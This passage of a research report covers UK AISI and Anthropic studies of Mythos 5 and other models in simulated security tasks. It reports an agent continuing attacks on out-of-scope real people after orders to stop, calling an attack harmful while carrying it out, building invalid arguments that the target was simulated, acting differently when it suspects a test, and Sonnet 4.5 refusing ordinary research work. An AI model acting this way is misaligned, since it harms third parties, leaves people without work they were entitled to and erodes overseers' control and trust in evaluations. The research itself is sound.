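The researchers then added a section stating again that these people were real and out of scope, with orders for the agent not to attack them and to undo what it had done. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%). Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model ever continued after such an order, but note that such limits would normally appear in the instructions, not in a summary.

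The other 22 runs show that Mythos 5 read the summary and could stop, so ignoring the summary can't explain why it continued when given the 16 clarifications. But the order had its own heading at the end, while the clarifications were scattered through long technical notes that still listed the attack among the next steps. The order may have worked partly because it was easier to notice. Putting the 16 clarifications under their own heading, without the order, would test this.

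### What the models answered when asked

As the researchers added clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. It gave this answer more than half the time after about four clarifications, but its attack rate stayed the same.

No copy contains both an answer and an action, so the researchers had to compare how often a model called the attack harmful with how often it attacked. A model that called the attack harmful in 60% of copies and attacked in 40% could still be consistent, because it might have attacked only in copies where it would have called the attack harmless. This can't explain Mythos 5's behavior with 16 clarifications, because it attacked in every copy, including those where it would have called the attack harmful.

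Järviniemi and colleagues report a similar gap in Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These models consistently said that attacking would harm a real person, yet often continued. Opus 5.5 never continued. The finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others.

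As with Shin's radiology reports, a direct question can also draw attention to facts that had not influenced the model while it worked.

In another experiment, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the person was simulated and that attacking would help with the task, so its answers became more consistent with its actions.

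New evidence doesn't seem to explain the shift. Opus 5 read the tool calls and results without the model's reasoning, and rated them as evidence against a link between the person and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, neutral in six and evidence for a link in one. Opus 5 had also simulated those results, so ideally people should check some of its ratings.

### Arguments that favour carrying on

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it continue. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers about whether the person was real.

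The most common argument appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers. The person's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred from this that the person was an AI agent, but human programmers who use such assistants have such files too. In 12% of its answers, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it really was 2026. Other arguments were circular. For example, the model reasoned that the challenge must have a solution and that the other routes had failed, so this person must be part of the challenge.

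Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability probably isn't the cause. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that answers "real" has little reason to argue that the person is simulated. Mythos 5 was among the models that most often gave the wrong answer, so its count would have been high even if its arguments were no worse than other models' arguments for the same conclusion. Comparing only the "simulated" answers would be fairer. The shift during the attack is better evidence, because the model became more convinced while most of its observations counted against its conclusion.

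The researchers suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning led to finished tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. One of the clarifications was that the attack would not lead to the protected data, which also complicates the explanation, because an agent trying only to finish the task should have tried something else. Mythos 5 may not have believed the clarification, or it may have been continuing with a plan it had already begun.

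### A hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and stated which systems the agent was allowed to attack. The table shows how often the agent reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver harmful code to someone it was not allowed to attack.

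| Model | Runs | Reached last stage | Main reason given for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
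| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but apparently for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it couldn't find a way through, a more capable model with the same attitude might succeed. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are indeed higher. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

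Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never reached the last stage here, although both often continued the attack in the replays. The replays began with an attack under way and counted preparation, while in these scenarios the agent had to start an attack and carry it through. A model that rarely starts something harmful may still continue it once it is under way.

### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the Institute's findings, examines the most serious run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 overstepped. It calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of both analyses, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier incident with the same model, but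 a somewhat smaller departure from the assigned task because Mythos 5 had first tried permitted methods.

The earlier incident is one of four in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those cases, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Claude therefore had a better reason to think that nothing it did was real.

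Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. The Institute says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. The two explanations are compatible, and neither organisation claims to explain the whole change.

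The Institute's doubt comes from what the models wrote while they worked. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it gave this purpose in 45% of its answers. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often while working and were better at identifying the purpose when asked.

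A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness would have to explain. Let a be the share of runs in which a model takes the scene for a test of its conduct. If it attacks at rate r₁ in those runs and r₀ in the rest, then

overall attack rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose that models never attack when they suspect such a test, so r₁ is 0. With a at 2% and an overall rate of 60%, r₀ is about 61% for Mythos 5. If Opus 5 had the same r₀, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to reach its overall rate of 1%. If the share were lower, training or some other change would have to account for part of the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the share of runs in which it mentions a test is only a minimum.

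The reasons that newer models gave also don't establish why they stopped. A model that stopped because an action was harmful would cite the harm, but so might a model that stopped to score well on a test of its conduct.

### How a changed fact can suggest a test

Evaluation awareness can confound any experiment that changes a morally important fact. Suppose a researcher adds a sentence to tell the agent that the target is a real person who would suffer. The sentence gives the agent a reason to stop, but it may also make the scene look more like a test of its conduct. If the attack rate falls, either effect could be the cause.

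This confound is unlikely to explain the result for Mythos 5, because suspecting a test of its conduct should have made it attack less, and it attacked in every run. Suspecting that the surroundings are simulated makes an attack more likely, since attacking an invented person harms nobody. In only 9% of the replay runs, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated, so the researchers don't think this suspicion explains its behaviour.

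This problem is serious for GPT-6 Astra, which correctly wrote in 89% of runs across the 100 scenarios that its tool results were made up. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, although the attacks still broke the limits in its instructions. The Institute left the model out of the main replay results for this reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5's output included this claim about a real person, and OpenAI has found such claims in 0.76% of its own internal traffic, which was real work.

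### Telling a test from real use

The Institute had tried to separate the causes of suspicion in an earlier study, from April 2026. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They varied four factors:

- the motivation for the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
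- the research activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- the replacement threat, meaning whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model
- autonomy, meaning whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. A language model flagged a few runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help, and the motivation for the research affected refusals most. Removing the replacement threat made no overall difference to refusals.

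The models were also more likely to mention that they might be in a test when the research concerned safety than when it concerned ordinary improvements. The motivation for the research, which had the largest effect on refusals, is therefore confounded with evaluation awareness. The replacement threat generally made the early Opus 4.5 more suspicious without changing the overall refusal rate, which is some evidence that suspicion wasn't the main cause.

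Refusals also occurred in real work, not only in tests. Sonnet 4.5 twice declined to help the Institute's staff with their own research, once when the task was only to format text describing these scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Another problem was that the simulator sometimes turned a harmless task into a provocative one. In one case, a project to improve a model's mathematics became one to make it solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. As in the later replays, the simulator was a language model that made up the user's messages and the tool results, and it had instructions to look for misconduct. The researchers removed those instructions for some conditions.

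To measure how realistic the scenes were, Souly and colleagues collected records of the Institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then extracted the tasks and reran them in the simulator. This let them separate suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by an unusual task.

| Environment | Ordinary task | Opportunity for sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
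| Real use | Records from the Institute's staff | No data |
| Simulator | Models could hardly tell it from real use | Models often recognised it as a test |

When the models had to choose which of two runs came from a test, most did worse than chance on the ordinary tasks. The best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and often cited the high stakes when explaining their choices. The simulator had removed most of the clues in the environment, but it couldn't make the sabotage tasks themselves look ordinary.

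If real users gave models equally sensitive tasks, the models might suspect a test there too and behave just as they do in the simulator. Suspicion caused by the task would then not make the results misleading. Nobody can check this without records of such tasks in real use, which are what the empty cell lacks.

The early Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its full reasoning. In these scenarios, the simulator could go back and try another approach if a model became suspicious, so the figures average over all attempts. Counting only the final attempt would have made the models look less suspicious than they were.

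### Current levels of awareness

Newer models suspect tests far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

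Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic used different scenarios and a stricter definition. It examined the models' internal activity and counted a case only if awareness of a test appeared to influence the model's choice.

These figures come from Anthropic's safety report on the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the report for giving little information about that effect. A share of 43% doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model that always suspects a test but acts the same either way (cheema calls this evaluation invariance) would be easier to judge than one that seldom suspects a test but changes its behaviour completely when it does.

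### Conditions that could separate the effects

Researchers could independently vary the target's status and the signs that someone is testing the agent's conduct, much as Za and colleagues did with identity and correlation. The instructions would describe the target as either a real outsider or a simulated person whom the agent has permission to attack. Half of the runs in each group would include the signs of testing.

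| Target | Signs of a conduct test | Agent that avoids harm | Agent that behaves well only when tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real outsider | Present | Stops | Stops |
| Real outsider | Absent | Stops | Continues |
| Authorised and simulated | Present | Continues | May stop |
| Authorised and simulated | Absent | Continues | Continues |

The second row distinguishes the two agents best. The authorised target is still needed, because an agent that stops in all four conditions may just have become unwilling to do this kind of work.

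The researchers would also need to check that the signs worked, for example by asking the model, in copies of some runs, what the task was for.

Researchers can easily add signs of a test, but a model that already suspects one in 96% of cases can hardly become more suspicious, so they have to reduce its suspicion instead. They could start from records of ordinary work, as Souly and colleagues did, and have a minor question about what the model is allowed to do come up during the task. The lower stakes should make the scenario look less like a test, although the results might not apply to more serious harm.

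A developer with access to the model's internal activity could instead weaken the activity associated with being tested and rerun the same scenario without changing a word. If attacks increased, the model's good behaviour would probably have depended on recognising the test. The developer would also need to try an unrelated internal change of the same size as a control, because disturbing a model's computation could itself make the model less careful.
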